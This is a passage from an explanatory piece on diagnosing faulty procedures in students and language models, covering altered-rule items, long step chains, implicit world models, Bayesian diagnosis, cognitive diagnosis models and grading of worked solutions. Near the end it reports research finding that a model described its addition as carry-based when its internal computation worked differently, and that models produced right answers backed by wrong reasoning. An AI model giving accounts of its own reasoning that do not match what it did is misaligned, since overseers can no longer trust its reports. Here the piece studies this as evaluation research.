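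Kelly and colleagues' choice of questions also affects the scores. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. This removes questions too easy to be informative, but it also selects for the weaknesses of those five models, a problem Gardner and colleagues warned about. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on simple questions in general.

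### Familiar tasks under changed rules

A model that has seen a task many times may have learned a method that works only under the usual rules. Changing a rule can reveal this. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so the number after 8 is written 10. Consider two additions in base nine:

| Item | Correct in base nine | Ignores the change | Converts to base ten but not back |
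|---|---|---|---|
| 41 + 32 | 73 | 73 | 66 |
| 47 + 35 | 83 | 82 | 75 |

In the base-9 sum 47 + 35, the units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The model should write 3 and carry 1, giving 83. A model that adds in base 10 writes 2 and gets 82. A model that converts the numbers to base 10 gets 43 and 32, and if it doesn't convert the total back, it answers 75. Nothing carries in 41 + 32, so a model that ignores the base still gets it right.

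On its own, lower accuracy in base nine could mean that the model ignores the instruction, or that it follows the instruction but makes more errors because it was trained on less base-nine arithmetic. The answer 82 is good evidence that the model ignores the instruction, especially if the same thing happens on other items.

Raw accuracy can also rise on a changed task for the wrong reason. In the test by Jawaid and colleagues, the last of five questions about each image describes a change to the scene and asks what would follow. All sixteen models scored higher on this question than on the fourth, which asks for several steps of reasoning about the unchanged image. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 37.7% on the fourth question and 47.4% on the fifth.

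But always giving the most common answer would have scored 27.5% on the earlier question and 41.4% on the last, so Claude Sonnet 5's lead over that strategy shrank from about 10 points to 6. Jawaid and colleagues adjusted the scores with the formula (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *a* is a model's accuracy and *b* is the accuracy of a constant answer. After the adjustment, only three of the ten company-hosted models did better on the question about a changed scene than on the earlier one, and four did worse than a constant answer would have. A model might always give the most common answer on any test, and an evaluator can calculate that strategy's score before testing any models.

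### Longer chains of the same steps

Another way to look for a shortcut is to make a task longer without adding any new kind of step. A model that has learned the step should be able to repeat it, while one that has learned to recognise short problems may not. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models two numbers and a list of instructions to carry out in order. One of their five-step procedures runs as follows, starting here from 6 and 3:

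| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the two starting numbers | 9 |
| Subtract the second starting number | 6 |
| Divide by the second starting number | 2 |
| Multiply by the result of the first step | 18 |
| Subtract the result of the second step | 12 |

If a model subtracts the result of the third step instead of the result of the second in the last step, it answers 16. We can make a longer item by running the five steps again with 12 in place of the 6, which gives 48.

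Panda and colleagues tested 15 models on 55,000 such items with between 5 and 95 steps. The models' first answers were correct on 63% of items with 5 steps and 20% of items with 95. Allowing steps to refer to results from up to seven steps earlier lowered accuracy by a further 24 percentage points on average. The models had open weights and from 1.5 billion to over a trillion parameters. They did not include the leading commercial models, which may do much better.

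Accuracy would fall with length even if a model followed the right procedure. A model that slips on 1% of steps and never catches a slip gets 95% of 5-step items right but only 38% of 95-step items. However, the figures Panda and colleagues report don't fit a single slip rate. A rate high enough to bring accuracy down to 63% after 5 steps would bring it close to zero after 95. The figures are averages over strong and weak models and over easy and hard operations, so we can't infer from the overall curve how any one model fails.

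Long procedures are also harder for reasons other than keeping track of steps. Running the example above five times in a row takes only 25 steps, but the result is 12,884,901,888. In the tests by Panda and colleagues, repeated multiplication produced some results larger than 10^190. Accuracy was about 35% higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Models also failed to give a readable answer about 25% more often on the longest items than on the shortest, and the researchers marked missing answers as wrong.

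A suitable control has the same number of steps but keeps the numbers small, for example by alternately adding 2 and subtracting 1. If a model can do 95 of those steps, length alone is not the problem. In another control, the model lists 95 given values in order and then repeats the last one, which shows whether it can produce a long enough answer in the required format.

When a model writes out its working, the number of steps is another clue. Panda and colleagues found that models increasingly wrote fewer steps than the procedure required. Skipping steps is a more specific fault than poor performance on long problems, and it may make particular wrong answers predictable.

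### Continuing a sequence

For some tasks, a correct procedure must track a *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. In a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection and the destination. A model can often give a plausible next step without knowing the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

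Longer continuations make a better test. Two sequences that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, but it may be many steps long.

Two versions of a seating puzzle make an item pair that can be used with any chatbot. Three people, A, B and C, sit in seats 1 to 3. The model is told in one version that A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2, and in the other that C is in seat 3 and A is in seat 1. Both versions allow only one arrangement, so a model that accepts "B is next to C" as a further statement in one should accept it in the other. Vafa and colleagues gave puzzles like this to eight language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but when two sets of statements allowed the same arrangements, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023,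 and current models are far stronger.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "east, north, north", and trained several transformers to predict the next direction. One model was trained only on shortest routes. Nearly all the next turns it predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes it gave for new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Yet when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model allowed the same continuations only 10% of the time.

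The researchers then used routes from a model trained on random walks to reconstruct the street map they implied. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone didn't explain the result.

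Detours revealed the practical consequences. At each turn, with a certain probability, the researchers replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one and let it continue from there. They made sure that the driver could still reach the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
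| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Someone with a correct map could cope with any of these detours. The model trained on shortest routes had no training examples of a driver off the best route, so even one detour was a distribution shift. The model trained on random routes had examples of drivers in many unusual places, and it was much more robust. Even so, Vafa and colleagues found that it treated equivalent routes alike only half the time and that its implied map was incoherent. Coping with detours therefore doesn't prove that a model tracks the true state.

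### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A prediction can also be right for a reason that doesn't carry over to related questions. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, but only Newton's gives the force on it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses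 divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each sample, and all five were physically meaningless. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is one of the masses, and didn't depend on distance at all.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the search program were adequate. Still, the transformer's formulas are better evidence that it had not learned Newton's law than of what it had learned instead, because the search program returns the best formula it can find even if the model is not using any formula.

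The input format may have been part of the problem. The researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the trained model represented only roughly which positions were close together. A model that represents distances poorly can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

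Liu and colleagues then trained models on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to make the models more robust. In models that could see 100 past positions, the internal values closely matched the dimensions of the ellipse, as if the models were fitting a curve, while in models that could see only two, they closely matched the force. The curve-fitting models predicted orbits more accurately, so an evaluator who chose a model by its score would have chosen one that fit ellipses, as Kepler did, rather than one that represented the force.

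A model can predict a planet's motion by working out the force from the latest positions or by fitting an ellipse to the whole sequence. On an undisturbed orbit, the two procedures would give nearly the same answers. An item can separate them by having something knock the planet into a new orbit halfway through the sequence. A model that works out the force should follow the new orbit as soon as the latest positions all come after the knock, while a model that fits an ellipse will be misled by the old positions.

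### Items that mislead

A wrong answer on a diagnostic item is evidence that a model's procedure is flawed only if nothing else explains the error. Five other explanations are common, and each needs its own control item.

The item may be harder for an unrelated reason, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. The control should have the same extra difficulty without requiring the step being tested. For the baker with 50 rolls, the control could use 54 rolls, a slightly larger number that divides exactly by six. For 47 + 35 in base nine, the same sum in base ten tests whether the model can carry at all, and asking which number follows 18 in base nine (20) tests whether it understands the notation. A model that passes both controls and still answers 82 has probably ignored the change of base.

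Ambiguous wording can make a correct procedure look faulty. Enevoldsen and colleagues found a question template about how much more likely someone is to roll a number greater than 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are a half and a quarter. The expected answer was 25, the difference in percentage points, but a model could reasonably answer 200, because the first event is twice as likely as the second, or, strictly, 100, because it is 100% more likely. They fixed the question by asking for the answer in percentage points, and the fixed version serves as the control. A model that answers 200 to the original and 25 to the fixed version has sound arithmetic.

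Leaving out information can have a similar effect. Vafa and colleagues also asked three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, to fill in a planet's missing force values from its positions and ten known values. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt never said that the values were forces, so a model might have known the law of gravity without realising that it applied. The natural control is the same prompt with that information added.

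A model may get an item right because it memorised the answer from its training data, and it may get an edited version wrong for the same reason. In an old riddle, a farmer has 17 sheep and all but 9 die, so 9 are left. If the edited version says that 9 die, the answer is 8. A model that still answers 9 might be recalling the riddle, or it might have a habit of repeating the last number it reads. A newly written question can tell these apart, such as one that asks how many of a museum's 23 clocks still work after 6 stop. A model that repeats the last number will answer 6, while one that was recalling the riddle should answer 17.

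Once a question is published, later models may be trained on it. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their exam and have released only about a fifth of them. Using a program to put new numbers into a question template offers some protection, but the wording stays the same and may match text in a model's training data. The new numbers should be about as large as the originals, or comparing results on the two versions will confuse the effect of memorisation with that of difficulty.

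Finally, the model may misread the input. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block automated programs. Some puzzles required the model to work out how an object would look after being rotated, folded or cut. These were supposed to test reasoning, but misreading the image caused 35 of the 63 failures. Across the whole test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 56 more attempts than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and misreadings accounted for 39 of those 56. Someone looking only at the scores might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was much better at spatial reasoning.

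In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. A good control is the same question with the letters and their colors given as text. If the model gets the text version right and the image version wrong, the problem is reading the sign. A similar control for long numbers is to have the model copy the number out before using it.

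As another control, Jawaid and colleagues added visual noise to their images to test whether poor legibility could explain the errors. Even the heaviest noise lowered accuracy by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by only 0.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This makes it unlikely that the errors came from difficulty detecting faint details. The models could still have misread the clean images, because a model that miscounts the sides of a shape in a clear image can make the same mistake in a noisy one.

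## Inferring the procedure from a pattern of answers

Even with well-chosen items and controls, an evaluator has to allow for slips when reading the answers. A student who answers 305 − 117 with 98 may have the Borrow-Across-Zero bug, or may know how to borrow and have forgotten a step this time. The evaluator can compare the two explanations with Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds between them before the test by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed answer under each.

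### Evidence from a single item

Suppose that one student in ten has the bug and the rest use the correct procedure. Every student slips on 5% of items, and a slip is equally likely to produce any of 50 other answers, so each of those has a probability of 0.1%. A student with the bug then answers 98 with probability 0.95, and a student without it does so with probability 0.001. After that answer, the odds in favor of the bug are

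(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 106 to 1.

Someone who recorded only that the answer was wrong would have much weaker evidence. Students with the bug get this item wrong 99.9% of the time and other students 5% of the time, so the odds that the student has the bug are (0.1 × 0.999) / (0.9 × 0.05), or about 2 to 1. A wrong answer on a second item that triggers the bug would raise them to 44 to 1. It would take three items marked only right or wrong to give stronger evidence than the single answer 98.

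The figure of 106 depends on slips being spread evenly, which is doubtful here, because a student who forgets just once to change the zero to a 9 also gets 98. If a tenth of all slips on this item produce 98, the odds fall to 21 to 1. But if the same student also answers 402 − 235 with 77 instead of 167, as the bug predicts, the odds rise to about 4,000 to 1, even if a tenth of the slips on that item produce 77.

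Bayes' rule compares only the explanations the evaluator has listed. Under both explanations, an answer of 212 is a slip with a probability of 0.1%, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for the correct procedure, even though a student with the smaller-from-larger bug would write 212. The evaluator can guard against this by adding an "unknown procedure" to the candidates. Suppose it has a prior of 5% and is equally likely to give any of the 50 wrong answers. After an answer of 212, an unknown procedure is about as likely as the other two explanations combined. After a second unexplained answer on another item, it is 21 times as likely.

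### When every answer is right

The earlier rule that it takes about 3/*p* random items to detect a bug with trigger rate *p* can also be used to bound a model's failure rate. If a model gets *n* trigger items right in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 3/*n* of such items. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 26% after ten correct answers, 3% after a hundred, and 1% after three hundred.

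Testing only on trigger items makes this bound much tighter. About 4% of random three-digit subtractions trigger Borrow-Across-Zero. If a model gets 100 out of 100 such items right, the bug can affect at most about 0.12% of random problems. Establishing the same limit with random problems would take about 2,500 of them, all answered correctly.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator drew the items independently from the kind of input that matters. A hundred problems that all subtract 117 provide less evidence than a hundred varied ones. The bound also covers only the fault that the items trigger, so the model may have others.

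### Skills and the Q-matrix

Much of the statistical work on diagnostic tests asks which skills a student has, instead of which procedure the student uses. These methods, called *cognitive diagnosis models*, start from a *Q-matrix*, a table of the skills each item requires. Here is one for three subtraction items:

| Item | Subtract within a column | Borrow | Borrow across a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
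| 58 − 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 315 − 117 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 305 − 117 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A student either has or lacks each skill, so three skills allow eight profiles. If a student needs every listed skill to get an item right, the eight profiles produce only four patterns of right and wrong answers. For example, anyone who can't subtract within a column gets all three items wrong, whatever else they know. *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis* (Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, 2000) describes how to reduce the number of profiles by ordering the skills. If students learn to subtract within a column first, then to borrow, then to borrow across a zero, only four profiles remain, and the three items separate them all.

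The most widely used of these models is DINA, which stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Let η be 1 if the student has every skill the item requires, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a correct answer is

(1 − *s*)^η × *g*^(1 − η).

Students with all the skills an item requires get it right with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the item's slip rate. Other students get it right with probability *g*, the item's guess rate. A program estimates *s* and *g* for each item and a skill profile for each student by finding the values that best fit all the students' right and wrong answers.

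The results depend heavily on the Q-matrix. According to *Curriculum Brain* (2026), experts have usually built these tables by hand, which has been the main barrier to using the models at scale. A skill profile is also less specific than a bug. Four of the repairs described earlier lead students to answer 305 − 117 with 98, 198, 118 or 108. In this Q-matrix, all four students simply lack the third skill.

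### Rule space

Kikumi Tatsuoka, who had also developed the error vectors for signed numbers, designed a method called *rule space* that can include faulty rules directly (Tatsuoka, 1987, *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*). It turns each student's right and wrong answers into a point on a plane. One coordinate is the student's estimated ability, and the other measures how unusual the pattern of answers is for someone of that ability. A student who gets the hard items right and the easy ones wrong may have an average score but a very unusual pattern.

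Each faulty rule also has a point, calculated from the items that a student following it without slips would get right. Students who make slips are scattered around the point for their rule. The method uses Bayes' rule to assign each student to a rule on the list. It can separate students with equal scores. But because it uses only which answers are wrong, two faulty rules that cause errors on the same items share a point.

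### False corrects counted as guesses

Tatsuoka describes a common bug in subtracting mixed numbers. When the first fraction is too small, the student takes 1 from the whole number and always adds 10 to the numerator. This works for tenths, so 3 4/10 − 1 7/10 becomes 2 14/10 − 1 7/10, and the student correctly answers 1 7/10. For 3 1/5 − 1 3/5, the student should turn the first number into 2 6/5, but writes 2 11/5 and gets 1 8/5 instead of 1 3/5.

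Both items require converting a whole into a fraction, a skill this student lacks, so the DINA model has to treat the correct answer on the tenths item as a guess. Suppose that of 100 students without the skill, 30 always add 10 and the other 70 get the item right by luck 5% of the time. The model would estimate a guess rate of 33.5% for the tenths item and apply it to all 100 students, even though 30 of them will get every such item right and then fail when the denominator changes.

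A second tenths item can reveal the problem. The DINA model assumes that guesses on different items are independent, so it predicts that 11% of these students will get both items right, but about 30% do. Researchers can look for such discrepancies by comparing the observed correlations between items with those the model predicts. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), which uses DINA for a physics test, applies a version of this check that averages the discrepancy over all pairs of items. An average can hide one badly fitting pair, so checking the worst pairs is useful too.

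A high guess rate on an open-ended question is a warning sign, since few people would write 1 7/10 by luck. Either some students are using a faulty procedure that works on that item, or the Q-matrix lists a skill that the item doesn't need. Tatsuoka gives an example of the second problem. A student can turn both mixed numbers into improper fractions before subtracting, which always works without borrowing. That student's correct answers may look like guesses or like evidence of borrowing, depending on what else the student gets right.

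### Misconceptions as traits

Another approach is to give each misconception its own column, marking the items on which it should cause errors. The habit of adding 10 would have a 1 for the fifths item and a 0 for the tenths item, so the model would predict the correct answer that the habit produces on the tenths item instead of attributing it to luck. *A Cognitive Diagnosis Model for Identifying Coexisting Skills and Misconceptions* (Kuo, Chen and de la Torre, 2018) proposed a model that estimates skills and misconceptions together. An earlier model had treated misconceptions as the only difference between students that affects their answers.

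Ma, Sorrel and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Purpose Model for Binary Data*, combine misconceptions with a single measure of overall ability. In one version of their model, the log odds of a correct answer are

δ₀ + δ₁θ + φ₁α₁ + φ₂α₂ + …

where θ is the student's ability, each α is 1 if the student has that misconception, and each φ is a negative number that measures the harm it does on that item. In another version, having any relevant misconception reduces the chance of success to the same low level, however able the student is.

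They tried both on the answers of 614 Chinese 11th graders to 20 multiple-choice questions about heat. The first version fitted better. By its estimate, 12% to 35% of students held each of four misconceptions, such as the belief that temperature is a property of a material. To estimate the test's accuracy, the researchers simulated a million students from the fitted model and inferred each student's misconceptions from their answers. They correctly judged whether a student held the misconception for 78% of students on one misconception and for 91% to 99% on the others. These figures are an upper estimate of the test's accuracy on real students because they depend on the model being true.

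The models of Kuo and Ma use only right and wrong marks. Other models also use which wrong option a student chooses, as in Bradshaw and Templin's *Combining Item Response Theory and Diagnostic Classification Models* (2014). There is some evidence that this helps. According to Elbulok, who studied how to measure skills and misconceptions together, Lee and Corter found in 2011 that including specific wrong answers and subskills made their diagnoses of misconceptions more accurate.

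### Skill profiles of language models

Several recent studies apply cognitive diagnosis to language models. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of accounting, and *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used questions from a Chinese medical exam bank. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) analysed existing results on competition mathematics, and *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined results from five benchmarks.

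| Study | Models | Items | Skills or topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 new, 101 from an existing test | 70 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 41 | 2,809 | 22 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 |

In the accounting study, experts wrote three questions for each of the 70 concepts, and their agreement on which question tested which concept was 0.937 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but three questions are few for deciding whether a model has mastered a concept. The medical study has the same weakness in radiology and neuroscience, with three questions on each. It reports that none of the 41 models had mastered liver disorders, although the best model answered 91% of all the questions correctly. The 15 questions on liver disorders are worth checking before concluding that every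 model lacks the knowledge.

In the mathematics study, a program first grouped the items by the text of the questions and solutions, then revised the groups to fit the models' answers. Some revisions make sense. For example, the program had put a problem about the shortest distance to a curve under "range of functions", then added "solve equations", which the solution does require. It also labeled a problem about adding up the odd numbers between 500 and 700 as requiring "game theory with integers", which Liu and colleagues call noise.

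The mathematics results also show that one answer can be weak evidence of whether a model has a skill. The average guess rate was 0.15, and the average slip rate was about a half. At those rates, for an item that needs one skill, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by only about 3, and a wrong answer reduces them by about 40%. Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with slip and guess rates of 20% or 30%. With 30 skills, 1,000 items and rates of 30%, it got 98% of individual skills right but recovered the complete profile only 51% to 61% of the time. The slip rate in the mathematics results was higher than in any of these simulations. Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between average mastery and accuracy, but they estimated mastery from the same answers.

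Arda and colleagues report more varied checks. A language model listed the skills each question required, and human annotators accepted 83.6% of a sample of 780 labels. When the researchers retrained their system, its skill estimates correlated at 0.96 with the earlier ones. On questions left out of training, a model's estimated skills correlated at 0.73 with its accuracy on those skills. This last result is the most persuasive because it involves predicting new answers.

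They also tried to profile 200 new models from a small number of answers. Twenty questions chosen adaptively predicted benchmark scores as accurately as 100 random ones, but skill profiles were harder to estimate. Even after 100 adaptive questions, the estimated profiles had an average correlation of only 0.53 with profiles based on all 7,618 available answers. A test long enough to estimate a model's score may therefore be much too short to diagnose its weaknesses.

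All four studies reduce each answer to right or wrong, so they can suggest where a model is weak but can't identify the procedure behind its errors. Arda and colleagues' system also assumes that gaining a skill never lowers the chance of a correct answer. Conflict-weight problems on the balance scale violate this assumption, because children get worse at them when they start to consider distance. A system that makes this assumption will misinterpret the pattern of answers when a cruder procedure happens to give the right answer.

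### Students who switch procedures

A more basic objection is that there may be no single procedure to find. VanLehn reports that students' bugs can appear and disappear over short periods, often with no teaching in between. Researchers call this *bug migration*. A student who switches between repairs, as Brown and VanLehn suspected some do, might answer 305 − 117 with 98 on Monday and 198 on Thursday.

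Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and Arnold (1989), in *On the Stability of Students' Rules of Operation for Solving Arithmetic Problems*, examined whether students changed rules within a single test. They gave 161 eighth graders 64 open questions on signed numbers, made up of two sets of 32 identical items in different random orders, and compared the rules each student seemed to use on the two sets. Students who had mastered the topic used the right rules consistently, but inconsistency was common among the others, which makes diagnosis hardest for the students who most need it.

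Results were even less encouraging on a test of pronouns. In *Diagnosing Students' Errors from Their Response Selections in Language Arts*, Webb, Herman and Cabello (1985) designed each wrong option to point to a specific misconception. Students' choices on matched items, and the reasons they gave for them, were too inconsistent to diagnose these misconceptions. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this, since options can lead students to judge what looks right. Choosing pronouns may also depend less on step-by-step rules than subtraction does.

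Switching procedures can be a sign of learning. Tatsuoka describes students as testing hypotheses and changing their theories as they get new information, and argues that tests should be able to record these changes. A diagnosis that averages over a whole test would miss that a student abandoned a bug halfway through.

Bayes' rule can also give misleading odds if every explanation assumes a single procedure. Suppose the student from the first example, with even slips, gives the bug's answer to one trigger item and the correct answer to the next. Each explanation now requires one slip with a probability of 0.1%, so the odds return to their starting value of 9 to 1 for the correct procedure. A third explanation is that the student picks one of the two procedures at random for each item. Even with a prior of only 1%, this explanation is more than twice as likely as the other two combined after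 the same two answers. After two more answers, one of each kind, the odds in its favor are about 570 to 1.

### Models that vary between samples

Language models can switch procedures too, and researchers have found one model using several arithmetic rules together. The same question can also get different answers by chance, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability and a program usually draws one at random. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* (2026) gave eight models a German medical school admission test several times, and some models were much less consistent between runs than others.

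A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. This makes answers easier to reproduce, but it hides how close the model was to answering differently. A model that assigns 51% probability to the correct answer to 305 − 117 and 49% to a wrong one would appear to have no fault on that item. To learn how a model behaves in use, an evaluator should test it at the temperature its users will have.

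Unlike students, models don't get tired, and an evaluator can ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten items that trigger Borrow-Across-Zero, asks each one 20 times, and finds that 60% of the answers are correct and the rest match the bug. If the model chooses between two procedures at random, most items should have between 8 and 16 correct answers. If the model instead gets six items right every time and four wrong every time, it is consistent, and the evaluator's description of the bug is missing a condition. The next step is to find what those four items have in common.

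Repeating an item is not a substitute for testing more items. The 200 answers in this example give strong evidence about ten problems and much weaker evidence about all the others, so they don't justify the bound of 3/200 even if every answer is correct.

### Fitting a mixture

When a model does use more than one procedure, the evaluator can estimate how often it uses each. In a *mixture model*, the probability of an answer is

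*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + …

where each *P* is the probability of that answer under one candidate procedure, allowing for slips, and each *w* is the share of the time that the model uses that procedure. The shares add up to 1, and a program finds the ones that make the observed answers most likely.

Suppose 118 of 200 answers to trigger items are correct, 70 match Borrow-Across-Zero and 12 fit neither procedure. If both procedures have the same slip rate, the estimated shares are about 63% for the correct procedure and 37% for Borrow-Across-Zero, with slips on roughly 6% of answers. The evaluator should also publish the raw counts, because the 12 unexplained answers may come from a third procedure rather than slips.

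When answers from several students or models are pooled, a share of 37% for a bug could mean that 37% of them always use it or that all of them use it 37% of the time. *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research* (2021) points out that most cognitive diagnosis models assume everyone solves a problem in the same way, and uses a mixture model to relax this assumption. Such mixtures can find real groups. In *Individual differences in fraction arithmetic learning* (2019), a computer model of how children learn fractions predicted four distinct patterns of performance. The paper confirmed these predictions in two data sets, using both a classification based on the theory and a statistical method that groups similar children.

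Mixtures also have weaknesses. Tatsuoka objects that models that sort students into classes need the number of classes in advance, require every student to belong to exactly one, and need very large amounts of data. Letting one person use several procedures removes the second restriction but makes the model more flexible, and with enough candidate procedures a mixture can fit almost any set of answers, including random ones. The diagnosis should therefore include a procedure only if that procedure accounts for several answers that no other candidate predicts.

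Some cases will still have no clear diagnosis. Before testing, the evaluator can set a threshold for naming a bug, such as requiring it to be at least 20 times as probable as all the other explanations combined. DEBUGGY left more than a third of one set of tests undiagnosed, while a method that always picks the nearest profile would have labeled them all. With a model, the evaluator can often collect more answers and try again. If the answers remain scattered, a fair report gives the share that fits each candidate and the share that fits none, rather than settling on one procedure.

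## Checking written steps and internal computation

Answers alone cannot always distinguish two procedures. The two carrying bugs, for example, always produce the same sums. With a language model, an evaluator can also examine the written steps and the internal computation. Most models will write out their working, and anyone with a copy of a model can read and change the numbers inside it while it runs. Either kind of evidence may also point to a fault that nobody had listed.

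### Grading the working

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, collected 10,734 worked solutions from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered school word problems, science questions, and questions that require combining facts from several sources. Some prompts supplied the relevant facts or asked the model to check its own work. Advani classed the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers as flawed, depending on the model:

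| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Word problems | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Combining facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

These figures are based on grades from three other language models, which marked every step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Each step received the majority grade. A solution's score is the average of its step grades, and Advani called the solution flawed if its score was below 0.8. Advani had tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and judged that 0.8 gave the best balance between catching flawed reasoning and avoiding false alarms.

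With this cut-off, the verdict depends on how many steps a model writes. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a five-step solution with one wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes. A ten-step solution can pass with two wrong steps, even if either would lead to a wrong answer on most other questions.

The validation is limited too. On a sample of 500 steps, the three graders had an agreement of 0.657, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to give the same grades, but those grades could still be wrong, because language models can share errors, as the three that diagnosed students' difficulties from tutoring conversations did.

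Even a modest error rate matters when a solution has several steps. If graders wrongly fail 10% of sound steps, they will class 34% of flawless four-step solutions as flawed. If they also catch 90% of the flawed solutions, an observed rate of 58%, the average across Advani's models, would correspond to a true rate of about 43%. An evaluator can measure both error rates by mixing in solutions that people have already checked carefully, some sound and some with known faults.

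It is still plausible that correct solutions often contain wrong steps. In the earlier study of Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in correct solutions were wrong. If wrong steps occurred independently, about 55% of four-step solutions would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because one mistake tends to lead to another and wrong steps therefore cluster in the same solutions. All these models are small, and stronger ones may well do better.

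### Detecting a bad justification for a right answer

A grader has to notice when the justification for a correct answer doesn't support it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten larger models on a version of this task. Each model had to give a correct answer with a deliberately wrong justification, then judge its own work in a separate query. The models averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the model as writer and as judge. If the judgement is yes or no, 0.58 corresponds to about 79% agreement.

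The results varied widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00, but the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the same as guessing. A low score may mean that the model missed the flaw or that it failed to write a flawed justification in the first place. A high score may only mean that the model planted obvious flaws. The test therefore doesn't show how well these models would detect a subtle flaw in someone else's working.

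Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that models whose outputs agreed with each other more often were more likely to repeat physician-confirmed medical mistakes. A model that consistently applies a wrong idea will mark its own errors as correct. In Advani's study, asking the small models to critique or verify their reasoning lowered their scores in 78% of the conditions. Using a separate grader and measuring its errors on known cases is safer.

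### Whether the steps are the procedure

Even perfect grading shows only whether the written steps are sound. Advani gives the example of a model that calculates 15% of 80 by writing 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. Either the two errors happened to cancel out, or the model got 12 in some other way and wrote steps to go with it. Asking for 15% of 60 would help show which, because a model that really multiplies by 0.2 should answer 12 instead of 9.

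Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, added two numbers and how it explained the addition. When the model added 36 and 59, one path inside it estimated that the sum was near 92. A separate path used only the last digits, looking up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

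According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. A correct description of the schoolbook method is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it.

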